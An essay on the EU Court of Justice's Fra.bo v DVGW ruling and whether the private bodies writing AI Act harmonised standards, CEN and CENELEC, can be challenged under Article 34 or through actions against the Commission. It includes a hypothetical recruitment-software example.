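# The Fra.bo ruling and the accountability of private bodies that write AI standards

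## How private standards become part of European product law and the AI Act

In *Fra.bo v DVGW* (Case C-171/11, 12 July 2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Treaty rules on the free movement of goods can bind a private association that sets technical standards and certifies that products meet them. Lawyers now cite the ruling in discussions of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, because two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that will show AI companies how to comply with the Act. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but doing so is the simplest way to satisfy a regulator. Private associations therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice, and it is unclear who can challenge their standards, and in which court.

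### The New Approach of 1985

A standards body is an organisation, usually a private association, that writes technical specifications for products or services. Most European countries have a national one, such as DIN in Germany. These national bodies are the members of CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). They vote on each European standard and must then adopt it as a national standard.

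National standards used to differ widely, so a product made to one country's standard was often hard to sell in another. *The New Approach to the New Approach* (Schepel, 2013) explains why European law could do little about this. Because the standards were private, most lawyers thought that the Treaty's ban on import restrictions did not apply to them, and the European Community had no power to harmonise them either. It could have replaced them all with legislation, and for some years it tried. One directive, on roll-over protection for narrow tractors, ran to 43 pages. Another, on lawnmower noise, was adopted six years after the Commission proposed it.

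A 1983 directive required national standards bodies to report their drafts to CEN and CENELEC and to stop work on subjects that a European standard was going to cover. It also gave the Commission a procedure for requesting European standards. A 1985 Council resolution built on this with a "New Approach", under which product laws would cover whole sectors and set out only "essential requirements", which are general legal duties, for instance on safety. The standards bodies would supply the detail in harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Authorities would presume that a product made to such a standard met the essential requirements.

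The New Approach was legally vulnerable because it looked much like a delegation of public powers to bodies outside the Community's institutions, which the Court had strictly limited in *Meroni* (1958). The Community responded by keeping standards separate from the law. Compliance with a harmonised standard stayed voluntary, so a manufacturer could always prove conformity another way. Legislators were to word the essential requirements precisely enough for authorities to enforce them without a standard. CEN remained free to refuse a request. The Commission long disclaimed responsibility for the content of standards, and its 2000 guide stated that the directives provided for no public check on that content. Schepel sees a paradox in this, because people long thought the system was lawful only if it was kept well apart from the law.

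The demand for precise wording did not last. The essential requirement in the General Product Safety Directive of 2001 was that a product present only minimal risk, at a level "considered as acceptable". Schepel calls this "a rather unfunny joke". A vaguer requirement leaves more for the standards body to decide.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Regulation 1025/2012, which the Parliament and the Council adopted three months after *Fra.bo*, gave the cooperation between the Commission and the standards bodies a formal legal basis.

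The European Commission starts the procedure by asking one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which covers telecommunications) to write standards on certain subjects by a deadline. It makes the request in a decision, which it adopts after consulting a committee of member states. Each body has a month to say whether it accepts. The Commission may also fund the work, and it reports that it has awarded CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards.

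A technical committee then drafts the standard. For AI, this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. The committee prefers to start from international standards, but these do not always fit the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from the Act's rule on quality management, so the Commission asked for a new standard. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and point out problems early, but do not help draft the text. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support.

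The national bodies then run a public enquiry, in which any interested party may comment, as CEN-CENELEC explained in a presentation on JTC 21. Liaison organisations, which have a formal link to the committee but no vote, may also comment. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text.

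CEN and CENELEC have relaxed this last step for AI. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), their technical board decided in October 2025 that JTC 21's drafts could go straight to publication if the national bodies had voted for them at the enquiry stage. It also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts. This saves time, but the national bodies can no longer reject a text after it has been changed in response to comments.

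A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission acts. Independent consultants check the annex, and the Commission reviews the standard against the law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that, if the result is positive, it adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It is much more involved than it was under the hands-off doctrine of 2000. Only the reference appears in the Journal, and the standards bodies sell the text.

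Once a standard is cited, products made to it have a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that doubts such a product must show that it breaks the law, whereas a manufacturer who has not used the standard must show that its product complies.

The formal objection is the only direct way to challenge the content of a harmonised standard under Regulation 1025/2012. A member state or the European Parliament may lodge one if it considers that the standard does not fully meet the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults experts and decides whether to publish the reference to the standard, publish it with restrictions or refuse to publish it. If the reference is already in the Official Journal, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw it. Companies whose products the standard shuts out and people harmed by compliant products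 cannot lodge a formal objection.

### Standards under the AI Act

The AI Act applies the same model to software. Most of its duties for AI systems fall on the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal benefits from the presumption of conformity.

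The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms, but missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, C(2025) 3871, which refers to the Act as adopted. CEN and CENELEC also missed the new deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

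The Commission asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment

Some of the legal duties behind this list are about as open-ended as the product safety clause that Schepel mocked. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk until what remains is acceptable, but does not define "acceptable". The standards may not define it either. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no levels, according to its German catalogue entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management*. If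 the final version keeps that wording, a provider could comply with the standard and still choose its own threshold.

A provider may also devise its own solution instead of following the standards. Its technical documentation must then describe in detail how the system meets the requirements, and it does not benefit from the presumption of conformity. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment internally either way. For a biometric system, it may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that national authorities have approved, so applying the standards can save the provider money. Some of the product laws in Annex I offer a similar choice, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act preserve it.

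Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if no standards body accepts its request, or if the standards are late, do not comply with the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard on the matter and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period. Before stepping in because of a delay, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity explains it, according to a recital of the Act (Springlex, 2024). Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes them somewhat harder to ignore.

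### The position in December 2026

One of the requested AI standards is finished and cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning their written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their AI. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so the standard seems not to have used the October 2025 shortcut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it that month as the first harmonised standard for the Act. But companies that followed it gained no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision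 (EU) 2026/2274, which the Official Journal published on 14 October.

EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation. Providers still have no cited standard for the properties of the AI system, such as its accuracy or the quality of its data. The European Parliament's briefing describes all the other requested standards as under development in October 2026. Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité gives a higher count for JTC 21, with 18 published documents and 35 in preparation, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which confer no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, by October. It refers their providers to a code of practice, which also carries no presumption of conformity.

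The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, postpones the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products under Annex I. The preamble gives the late standards as a reason, along with late common specifications and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The AI Act did not make its duties conditional on finished standards, but the legislature moved the dates because it considered that companies would find compliance too difficult and expensive without standards. The regulation also calls for further requests to the standards bodies, for standards that combine the AI Act with the product laws in Annex I.

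### Article 34 TFEU and horizontal effect

*Fra.bo* concerned a different body of law, the free movement of goods. Article 34 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits import quotas between member states and all "measures having equivalent effect". Since *Dassonville* (1974), the Court has read that phrase to cover any trading rule of a member state that can hinder trade, even indirectly or potentially. Technical rules are a common example. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out a weaker French liqueur that was lawful in France, and the Court found a breach. A state can defend such a rule on grounds such as public health or consumer protection, but the rule must be proportionate to that aim.

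Companies can rely on Article 34 directly in a national court. Lawyers call this vertical effect when the claim is against a state. A Treaty rule has horizontal effect if it also applies against a private party, such as an association or another company. The Court accepted horizontal effect for the free movement of workers and services in *Walrave* (1974), which concerned the rules of an international cycling federation. It reasoned that states would abolish barriers in vain if private associations could put up new ones through their own collective rules.

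The Court had been more cautious about goods. It applied Article 34 to state measures and to bodies that the state controlled or financed, and left private conduct mainly to competition law. Article 34 therefore appeared not to cover private standards bodies without such ties, which was one of the two problems the New Approach had set out to solve. In Schepel's view, the New Approach would probably never have come about if the Court had decided *Fra.bo* thirty years earlier, since importers could then have used the Treaty to challenge national standards.

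## What the Court decided in Fra.bo

### The dispute over the certificate

Fra.bo, a company from the Brescia area in northern Italy, made copper fittings, which join two lengths of water or gas pipe. Germany was its main market, and to sell there it wanted a certificate from DVGW, the German association for the gas and water industry. The certificate was optional, but *Da Düsseldorf a Lussemburgo e ritorno* (Plaia, 2014) describes it as decisive for placing plumbing products on the German market.

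DVGW is a non-profit association under private law that dates from 1859. It had about 350 technical standards for the water sector and certified products against them. Public bodies are a small minority of its members. DVGW's *Jahresbericht 2013*, its annual report, lists 13,763 members, of whom 10,174 were individuals and only 255 were public authorities, institutions and other organisations.

A German regulation, the AVBWasserV, gave the certificate much of its value. It sets the general terms on which water companies supply their customers, and it allowed only products that followed the "acknowledged rules of technology" in plumbing connected to the public supply. Products with DVGW's mark were presumed to meet this condition. In the version that Plaia quotes, products lawfully made in another member state also qualified if they gave the same lasting level of protection, but no such presumption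 applied to them. The EU had not harmonised the rules for these fittings, so Fra.bo could not rely on a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

Fra.bo applied at the end of 1999 and received a five-year certificate in November 2000. After complaints from third parties, DVGW reassessed the fitting. It rejected a test report from an Italian laboratory because it had not approved the laboratory. It also changed the relevant standard, W 534. As Nowak explains in *Neues zur unmittelbaren horizontalen Drittwirkung und zur Konvergenz der Grundfreiheiten*, the new version required the fitting's rubber-like sealing ring to withstand 110°C for 3,000 hours, or 125 days. The aim was to make certified products last longer. Existing certificate holders had three months to apply for an additional certificate under the new rule.

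Fra.bo did not apply, and it never put its fittings through the 3,000-hour test. DVGW cancelled the certificate in June 2005 and then refused to extend it, saying there was no longer anything to extend. The dispute also reached the European Parliament, where Locatelli (2007) submitted a written question to the Commission, *Obstacles posed by a German certification body to free competition in fittings*. It complained that DVGW had a monopoly on certifying such products and that German legislation referred to its marks and rules as if they were compulsory.

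Fra.bo sued DVGW in the regional court in Cologne and lost. The court held that DVGW was free to set its own conditions for a certificate. According to an unsigned digest of the case, *Can Article 28 EC (now Article 34 TFEU) be applied to a…* (2012), DVGW argued that only Germany could be held responsible for a breach of the free movement of goods, so a private association could set stricter standards than other member states had and accept reports only from laboratories it had accredited. This position was defensible in 2005, because the Court of Justice had held the state responsible for failing to stop private individuals who obstructed trade, for instance by destroying imported farm produce.

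Fra.bo appealed to the higher regional court in Düsseldorf, which paused the case and referred two questions to the Court of Justice. In this procedure, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts. The Düsseldorf court first asked whether the free movement of goods binds a private body that writes technical standards and certifies products, if national law expressly treats the certified products as lawful and this makes uncertified products considerably harder to sell. If not, it asked whether EU competition law's ban on anticompetitive agreements, now in Article 101 TFEU, applied instead.

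### The Court's reasoning

The Court's short judgment begins with its established case law on states. Under that case law, a measure can restrict trade without keeping a product out, if it might discourage an importer from selling the product. A state also breaches the Treaty if, without a valid justification, it encourages sellers of construction products from other member states to obtain a national mark, or refuses to recognise equivalent foreign approvals.

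The Court could not treat DVGW as a state body, because Germany did not finance it and had no decisive influence over its standards or certificates. The Court therefore asked whether, given the laws and regulations around it, DVGW's activities restricted trade "in the same manner as do measures imposed by the State". European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012), a commentary from the day after the ruling, sets out the three findings the Court relied on.

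German law treated products with a DVGW certificate as compliant. DVGW had no formal monopoly, because the regulation also mentioned the marks of other accredited bodies. But the Court found that DVGW was in practice the only body able to certify the copper fittings in question.

A manufacturer without a certificate could also hire an independent expert to report on whether its product met the acknowledged rules of technology. The Court considered this route "of little or no practical use" because of the administrative difficulties and the extra cost.

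Finally, the Court found that almost all German consumers bought fittings with a DVGW certificate. A water company and its customer could in principle choose uncertified fittings, because the AVBWasserV only laid down general terms of sale and they could agree on different ones.

From this the Court concluded that DVGW, through its authority to certify, "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market". It ruled that the Treaty article "applies to standardisation and certification activities of a private-law body" if national law treats products certified by that body as compliant and this restricts the marketing of products that the body has not certified. The ruling covers both writing standards and certifying products, although the Court derived DVGW's power only from certification. DVGW did both, so the Court did not need to consider a body that only writes standards.

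### The Advocate General's Opinion

An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges in a public opinion before they decide. In her Opinion of 28 March 2012, Advocate General Verica Trstenjak recommended the result the Court later reached, but she based it much more openly than the Court did on the power of private bodies.

Trstenjak relied on earlier cases in which the Court had applied other Treaty freedoms to private organisations. *Bosman* (1995) concerned the transfer rules of football associations, and *Viking* and *Laval* (both 2007) concerned industrial action by trade unions. In each case a private organisation used its collective power to regulate work or services across a whole sector. Trstenjak argued by analogy that DVGW could in practice decide which fittings companies could sell in Germany.

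The Opinion gives two reasons for extending these cases to goods. The first, taken from *Walrave*, is that private parties could otherwise put back the barriers that states remove. The second is equal treatment between member states. Some leave technical standards to public bodies, which must respect the free movement of goods, and others leave them to private associations. If the Treaty did not bind the associations, the same rule about copper fittings could be open to challenge in one country but not in another.

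The judges reached the same result without most of this argument. Schepel points out that they cited none of the cases on private associations. They also avoided the term "horizontal effect", which, according to Plaia, appears only in the Opinion. The difference affects how far the ruling extends, because Trstenjak's reasoning could apply to any private body that in practice makes the rules for a market, whereas the Court's answer covers bodies whose certificates have a privileged status in national law.

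### The questions left open

The Court decided that Article 34 applied to DVGW, but did not find that DVGW had broken it. DVGW might still have had a valid justification for its rules, but the judgment mentions justification only in summarising the case law on states. European Law Blog infers that a private body, like a state, must give a valid reason for favouring national marks or refusing foreign test reports.

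That leaves open which reasons count as justification. Nowak asks whether a private body may rely only on the grounds that the Treaty lists for states, or also on unwritten public interests, private interests and its own fundamental rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business. This was a practical problem for DVGW because the 3,000-hour test was meant to make fittings last longer. Durability may be a sensible aim for an industry association, but it is harder to present as a matter of public health. Trstenjak had discussed justification in more detail and invited the Düsseldorf court to refer the case again if it needed guidance.

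The Court also gave no thresholds. European Law Blog raises the question of whether the result would have been different if a certain share of German consumers had ignored DVGW's mark, or if the independent expert's report had been easier to obtain. The case was extreme on both points, so the judgment gives little guidance on a body with, for example, half the market and a workable competitor.

The Court did not answer the competition-law question, because the Düsseldorf court had asked it only in case Article 34 did not apply. This left open whether DVGW's standard-setting was an economic activity under the competition rules and whether its decisions counted as those of an association of companies. DVGW had argued that, as a standards body, it did not pursue an economic activity. Nowak regrets that the question went unanswered, because competition law already binds private parties and might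 in some situations make it unnecessary to extend Article 34 to them.

### The outcome in Düsseldorf

On 14 August 2013, thirteen months after the ruling, the Düsseldorf court decided the appeal in Fra.bo's favour. It held that Article 34 bound DVGW, that DVGW could not introduce unjustified tests that hindered imports, and that the cancellation of the certificate was unlawful. According to Plaia, the 3,000-hour test counted against DVGW because it served to prolong the life of the pipes rather than to protect the health of people who drink the water.

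DVGW argued that the freedom of association in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights justified its decision. The court rejected this defence and so answered at least part of the question the Court of Justice had left open, without making a second reference. It also found that DVGW had acted intentionally or negligently and owed Fra.bo damages under the German Civil Code, since it was highly probable that the company had suffered a loss. Plaia reports that by then Fra.bo had been out of its main market for almost ten years.

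In its annual report for the same year, DVGW wrote that European legislation and case law were giving national bodies less freedom to set technical rules, and named the free movement of goods as a typical example. It asked whether this would lower quality and protection in the gas and water industry.

### Rival readings of the judgment

Scholars agree on the result but not on why Article 34 applied to DVGW. Many see the ruling as a rule about private power over a market. According to Nowak, the Court expressly accepted for the first time that the free movement of goods can bind private parties, which brought the rules on goods closer to those on workers and services. The European law scholar Barend van Leeuwen describes the change as a move "from status to impact". Before *Fra.bo*, the Court looked mainly at a body's status, meaning its ties to the state. In 2002, for example, it held Germany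 responsible for a quality label for German food, although a private company ran the scheme, because a statute had set up the fund behind the scheme and required the industry to pay for it. DVGW had no comparable ties, and the Court looked instead at the impact of its activities on trade.

Later case law has also brought private certification within the reach of EU law, though by other means. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen discuss *Schmitt* (2017), which concerned the possible liability of the certification body TÜV Rheinland to women with defective breast implants. They see the case as part of a trend in which the Court gradually subjects private regulation to fundamental principles of EU law.

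Schepel proposes a much narrower reading, based on *Commission v Belgium* (C-227/06), a little-known judgment of 2008. Belgian law presumed that products with the mark of IBN, the national standards body, met legal requirements. The Court held that a state can infringe the free movement of goods even if it only "encourages" companies to obtain a national mark for products lawfully on sale in another member state. The Commission had complained about both the Belgian legislation and IBN's own activities, but the Court could easily classify those activities as state measures because of IBN's legal status.

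The German regulation worked in much the same way, favouring DVGW's certificate without requiring it. Schepel therefore thinks the real problem in *Fra.bo* was the regulation. The Court of Justice worded its answer in terms of DVGW because the Düsseldorf court had asked about DVGW, but it assessed German law. On this view, the ruling establishes only that a state measure of this kind does not become lawful just because the standards and certificates it promotes are private.

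This would explain why the judges did not examine whether the 3,000-hour test was reasonable or whether DVGW should have accepted the Italian laboratory's report. Schepel argues that if the breach lies in encouraging companies to seek a certificate, it makes no difference whether the fittings must withstand 3,000 hours of heat or five minutes.

The narrow reading fits the wording of the answer less well, because the Court said that the Treaty article applies to the private body's activities. It is also hard to reconcile with the outcome in Düsseldorf, where the court examined the test itself and ordered DVGW, not Germany, to pay. A national court cannot settle what the Court of Justice meant, but this decision shows that a judge could apply the ruling directly to a private association. Schepel has not fully committed to the narrow view. In another 2013 commentary, which Plaia quotes, he called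 the judgment "disastrously ambiguous" but concluded that the free movement of goods now applied to private parties in certain cases.

Other scholars take a position between the two. Peter Oliver calls *Fra.bo* a case of false horizontal effect, and Plaia links this to what Catherine Barnard calls an extended form of vertical effect. On this view, DVGW was private, but in practice it acted in the state's sphere because a state regulation had helped make its certificate indispensable. This reading accounts for both conditions in the Court's answer. It also implies that market power alone is not enough, so a trade association whose mark every buyer demands would fall outside the ruling if no law recognised the mark. The Court has not excluded a wider rule, but it did not need one to decide this case.

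Plaia accepts extended vertical effect but explains it through competition law. In his view, DVGW behaved like a dominant company, and Article 34 served to cover conduct that competition law could not reach for formal reasons. He concludes that courts should not use Article 34 against private conduct whose effect on the market is so small that competition law would allow it. The weak point is his premise that competition law could not reach DVGW, which DVGW itself argued but the Court of Justice never ruled on.

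## Whether the ruling reaches CEN and CENELEC

No court has applied *Fra.bo* to CEN or CENELEC. The case for doing so comes mainly from Schepel, who argued in 2013 that the judgment had exposed every harmonised standard to legal challenge, probably without the Court intending it.

### Schepel's extension of the ruling

Schepel starts from case law under which Article 34 binds the EU's own institutions as well as the member states, so a Commission measure that dissuades companies from marketing their products can fall under it. He then compares the New Approach with the German rules on fittings. Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, as DVGW's certificate was, but he considers it prohibitively expensive and complicated to prove compliance any other way. In practice, buyers choose only products with the CE mark, much as German buyers chose only fittings certified by DVGW. CEN therefore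 "in reality" controls entry to the internal market, and Schepel finds it hard to think of a good reason why Article 34 should not apply.

If he is right, manufacturers could go to any court in the EU to challenge the national version of a standard that shuts out their products. They would not necessarily win, because the essential requirements usually serve aims, such as safety, that can justify a restriction on trade. But CEN would have to explain why its standard was necessary and proportionate, and the Commission would have to explain why it thought the standard met the essential requirements.

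The comparison has weak points. Schepel gives no figures for the cost of alternative proof. Also, DVGW's mark meant that DVGW had approved the fitting, whereas manufacturers put the CE mark on their own products, and must do so whether they followed a harmonised standard or proved compliance in another way. A buyer who insists on the CE mark is therefore asking for a lawful product, not necessarily one made to CEN's standard.

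Schepel's extension is also hard to reconcile with his own narrow reading of *Fra.bo*, in which the problem was the German regulation, not DVGW's conduct. The European counterpart of that regulation is the Commission's decision to cite a standard. Cuccuru (2018), in *European Judiciary and Harmonised Standards*, prefers the narrow reading for this reason and concludes that an excluded manufacturer should sue the Commission.

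### Actions against the Commission's citation decision

Article 263 TFEU allows the EU courts to annul acts of the EU institutions. For decades it was doubtful whether publishing a reference to a standard was such an act. Under a 1973 directive on electrical equipment, references were published only "for purposes of information". Schepel shows how the legal texts changed. In early directives, the Commission merely informed a member state whether a disputed standard had to be withdrawn. From 2008, the model clause required the Commission to decide whether to publish the reference. Regulation 1025/2012 then required it to publish the reference if the standard satisfies the legal requirements, so it has to check whether the standard does.

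The Treaty of Lisbon had meanwhile made it easier for companies to sue. Before 2009, a company had to show that an act affected it individually, which was very hard when the measure applied to a whole industry. It no longer has to show this for a "regulatory act", a general measure that is not legislation, if the act concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. The Commission could still argue that a voluntary standard does not directly affect a manufacturer who is free to comply in another way. Schepel thinks *Fra.bo* defeats that argument, because the Court disregarded alternatives that were of little practical use. He notes the odd result that almost anyone with a grievance can challenge the citation of a private standard, while a technical rule in a directive remains protected from these actions because it is legislation.

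In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, confirmed that a decision to publish a harmonised standard is a legal act that a company can ask the courts to annul, as Cuccuru notes. An Italian company had built a lawnmower to a 2006 harmonised standard that set no minimum distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 version required 120 mm, and the mower had 87 mm. Latvia acted to keep the mower off the market, the Commission declared this justified, and the company sued the Commission. The court found that the Commission had made an error of law. The facts resemble those of *Fra.bo*, since a revised standard shut an Italian manufacturer out of a foreign market. But the company relied on the EU's machinery directive, not Article 34, and it challenged the Commission's decision about the Latvian measure, not the decision to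 publish the standard.

It is unsettled how closely a court would examine a citation decision. Cuccuru expects the judges to defer to the Commission, as they do in technically complex competition cases. In those cases they check the procedure, the reasons given and the accuracy of the facts, and otherwise intervene only for a manifest error or a misuse of powers. Tretow (2026) argues in *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen* that the Commission must check the content of a standard against EU law before citing it, and that the Court must be able to review that check in full. He is responding to a 2020 legal opinion for the German economics ministry, which argued that the Commission should make a largely formal comparison between the standard and the request. The Commission says it reviews AI standards "substantively".

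Tretow would let the Commission rely on the standards bodies' expertise for technical details, but expects it to examine a standard more closely where the standard settles a question of values. AI standards raise many such questions. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, gives the example of deciding when a dataset is "sufficiently representative" and how much intrusion into privacy is acceptable to achieve that.

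### The warning about paralysis

Schepel did not welcome the result he predicted. He accepted that private interests dominate the standards bodies, which have enormous power and are accountable to no one in particular. But he feared "wholesale paralysis" if every manufacturer could complain in every court about every unfavourable standard. CEN lacked the lawyers to defend its standards, the Commission lacked the engineers, and the judges would probably not understand the technical questions.

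He illustrates this with *Latchways* (2010), in which a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice to interpret a standard for anchor devices that protect people from falls. One issue was whether a device could carry the CE mark after failing to resist a force of 10 kilonewtons in a test. The Court avoided the subject because the standard's citation in the Official Journal had expressly excluded these devices from the presumption of conformity. Schepel questions whether the Court understands technical terms such as "kilonewton".

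The expected flood of cases had not arrived by late 2017. Cuccuru counted six decisions on formal objections since Regulation 1025/2012 took effect, and no actions to annul the citation of a standard. He thinks manufacturers would struggle to prove that the presumption of conformity is what makes a standard restrict trade, since companies may also follow the standard because it is good or because it records existing industry practice. The Court would then have to compare the standard with the alternatives available when the Commission cited it, including having no standard at all. Other potential claimants have reasons not to sue. National standards bodies that lose a vote can use CEN and CENELEC's internal appeal procedure, and the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses depend on the Commission for funding.

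These obstacles make paralysis unlikely, but they also make Article 263 a weak check on standards. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen view litigation more favourably in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. They concede that private standards could lose their appeal if courts treat them like public regulation, but welcome the added protection for people and companies that standards affect.

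### A hypothetical recruitment system

The following example, including the standard's test, is hypothetical. A twelve-person company in Portugal sells employers in Germany software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk. A cited harmonised standard requires providers to test for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups, using thousands of real applications labelled by sex and ethnic origin.

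The company has no such data. It takes existing applications, changes only the details that reveal an applicant's group, and checks whether the ranking stays the same. We assume that, for this product, its method detects discrimination at least as well as the test in the standard.

| Finding in *Fra.bo* | The company's position | Market evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| German law presumed that certified fittings complied. | The AI Act presumes that systems built to the standard comply. The company has to prove that its own method meets the same requirement. | None, because this follows from the Act. |
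| The alternative to certification was of little practical use. | The company can document its own method and assess the system itself, without an outside expert. | The extra cost of documentation and legal advice, and how often authorities reject alternative methods. |
| Almost all buyers chose certified fittings. | The system carries the CE mark either way. | The share of employers that demand compliance with the standard itself. |

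The second finding would be the hardest to establish. Goodman calls harmonised standards the easiest and safest way to comply, but other methods could be harder and still be usable. Much would depend on how the authorities treated those methods. In the lawnmower case, Latvia's regulator maintained that a manufacturer using another method had to show at least the level of safety the standard provided. If German regulators took that approach to AI, the standard would become the benchmark even for companies that did not follow it.

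On the third finding, the company might point to public employers, because EU procurement law encourages public buyers to use European standards to describe what they want. Nobody can yet measure how private employers will behave, since the duties for recruitment systems apply only from December 2027.

If Article 34 applied, the company would still have to show a restriction on trade between member states. The European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36* (2021) explains that even a slight hindrance can count, but not one whose effect is too uncertain and indirect. The company sells across a border, as the rule requires, but it faces the same standard in Portugal as in Germany. Fra.bo could sell its fittings lawfully in Italy but faced a second set of rules in Germany, which is the typical problem that Article 34 addresses. A single European standard removes that double burden, so the company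 would have to argue that the standard obstructs access to the German market even though it treats everyone alike.

The defence would be that the test prevents discrimination in hiring, which a court would very likely accept as a legitimate aim. The court would then consider whether the test is proportionate to that aim. The company's best argument is that the standard could have allowed equivalent methods without reducing the protection of applicants, and it would need technical evidence that its own method is equivalent. This argument could persuade a judge who weighed the alternatives afresh. It would be much less likely to succeed against an EU institution, because the Commission's guide states that the courts will question an institution's measure under Article 34 only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective.

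The company could sue the Commission in the General Court to annul the citation, and has two months under the Treaty to do so. Winning would help only partly, because it would remove the standard's presumption of conformity without giving one to the company's method.

The Portuguese company could not sue CEN in the General Court under Article 263, because CEN is not an EU institution. When two campaign groups wanted access to four of CEN's harmonised standards, they sued the Commission there, and CEN intervened in the Commission's support. The company could try a Belgian court, since CEN is based in Brussels, or sue DIN in Germany over the national version of the standard. Either court could ask the Court of Justice whether Article 34 applies, but neither could itself annul the Commission's decision. The company would also need a legal basis for its claim. Fra.bo had a certification contract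 with DVGW, but the Portuguese company has no contract with CEN or DIN.

The company's most practical course may be to assess its own system, document its method and start selling, without suing anyone. If a German authority objects, the company can challenge that decision in a German court and argue that its system meets the AI Act. It needs neither *Fra.bo* nor Article 34 to do this. The claim that the standard controls access to the market becomes weaker the easier this route proves to be.

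### DVGW compared with CEN and CENELEC

The Court held that DVGW's power over the market came from its authority to certify, but CEN and CENELEC do not certify products. Under the AI Act, either the provider or a notified body assesses the system, so neither organisation refuses certification to a company. A claim against either would therefore have to rest on its standard-writing alone, and *Fra.bo* left open whether that is enough.

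The source of the legal privilege also differs. DVGW's privilege came from national law, as the Court's answer requires, whereas AI standards get their legal effect from an EU regulation and a Commission decision. A court would have to extend that answer to cover AI standards. Schepel's point that Article 34 also binds the EU institutions makes this possible, but the claim would then be against the Commission and judged under the more lenient test.

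The Commission's role supports the same conclusion, because it is much more closely involved in harmonised standards than Germany was in DVGW's. Tretow therefore sees no need to decide whether the courts can review the standards bodies directly. He thinks the question would arise only if the Commission had no power to check the content of standards. *Bosman*, the ruling on football transfers, would then offer some support for direct review, although he does not think it applies straightforwardly.

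In one respect, CEN and CENELEC have more power than the comparison with DVGW suggests. DVGW had no formal monopoly, whereas only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards. Member states may not add requirements for products that comply with a harmonised standard. If power over a market were the only test, CEN and CENELEC would meet it at least as clearly as DVGW did.

### EU harmonisation and the status of software

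Article 34 mainly applies where the EU has not fully harmonised the rules. According to the Commission's guide, once EU legislation covers a matter exhaustively, courts assess national measures against that legislation, not the Treaty. In *Ragn-Sells* (2013), for example, the Court did not examine Article 34 because an EU regulation governed the waste shipments. Fra.bo could rely on Article 34 because the EU had no harmonised rules for its fittings.

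The AI Act harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems, so if a German authority demanded an additional test, the Portuguese company would probably rely on the Act. This does not completely exclude Article 34, because the principle concerns national measures, and a Commission decision is not one. But Article 34 has a much smaller role here than it had in *Fra.bo*. No court has yet decided how far the Act's harmonisation is exhaustive.

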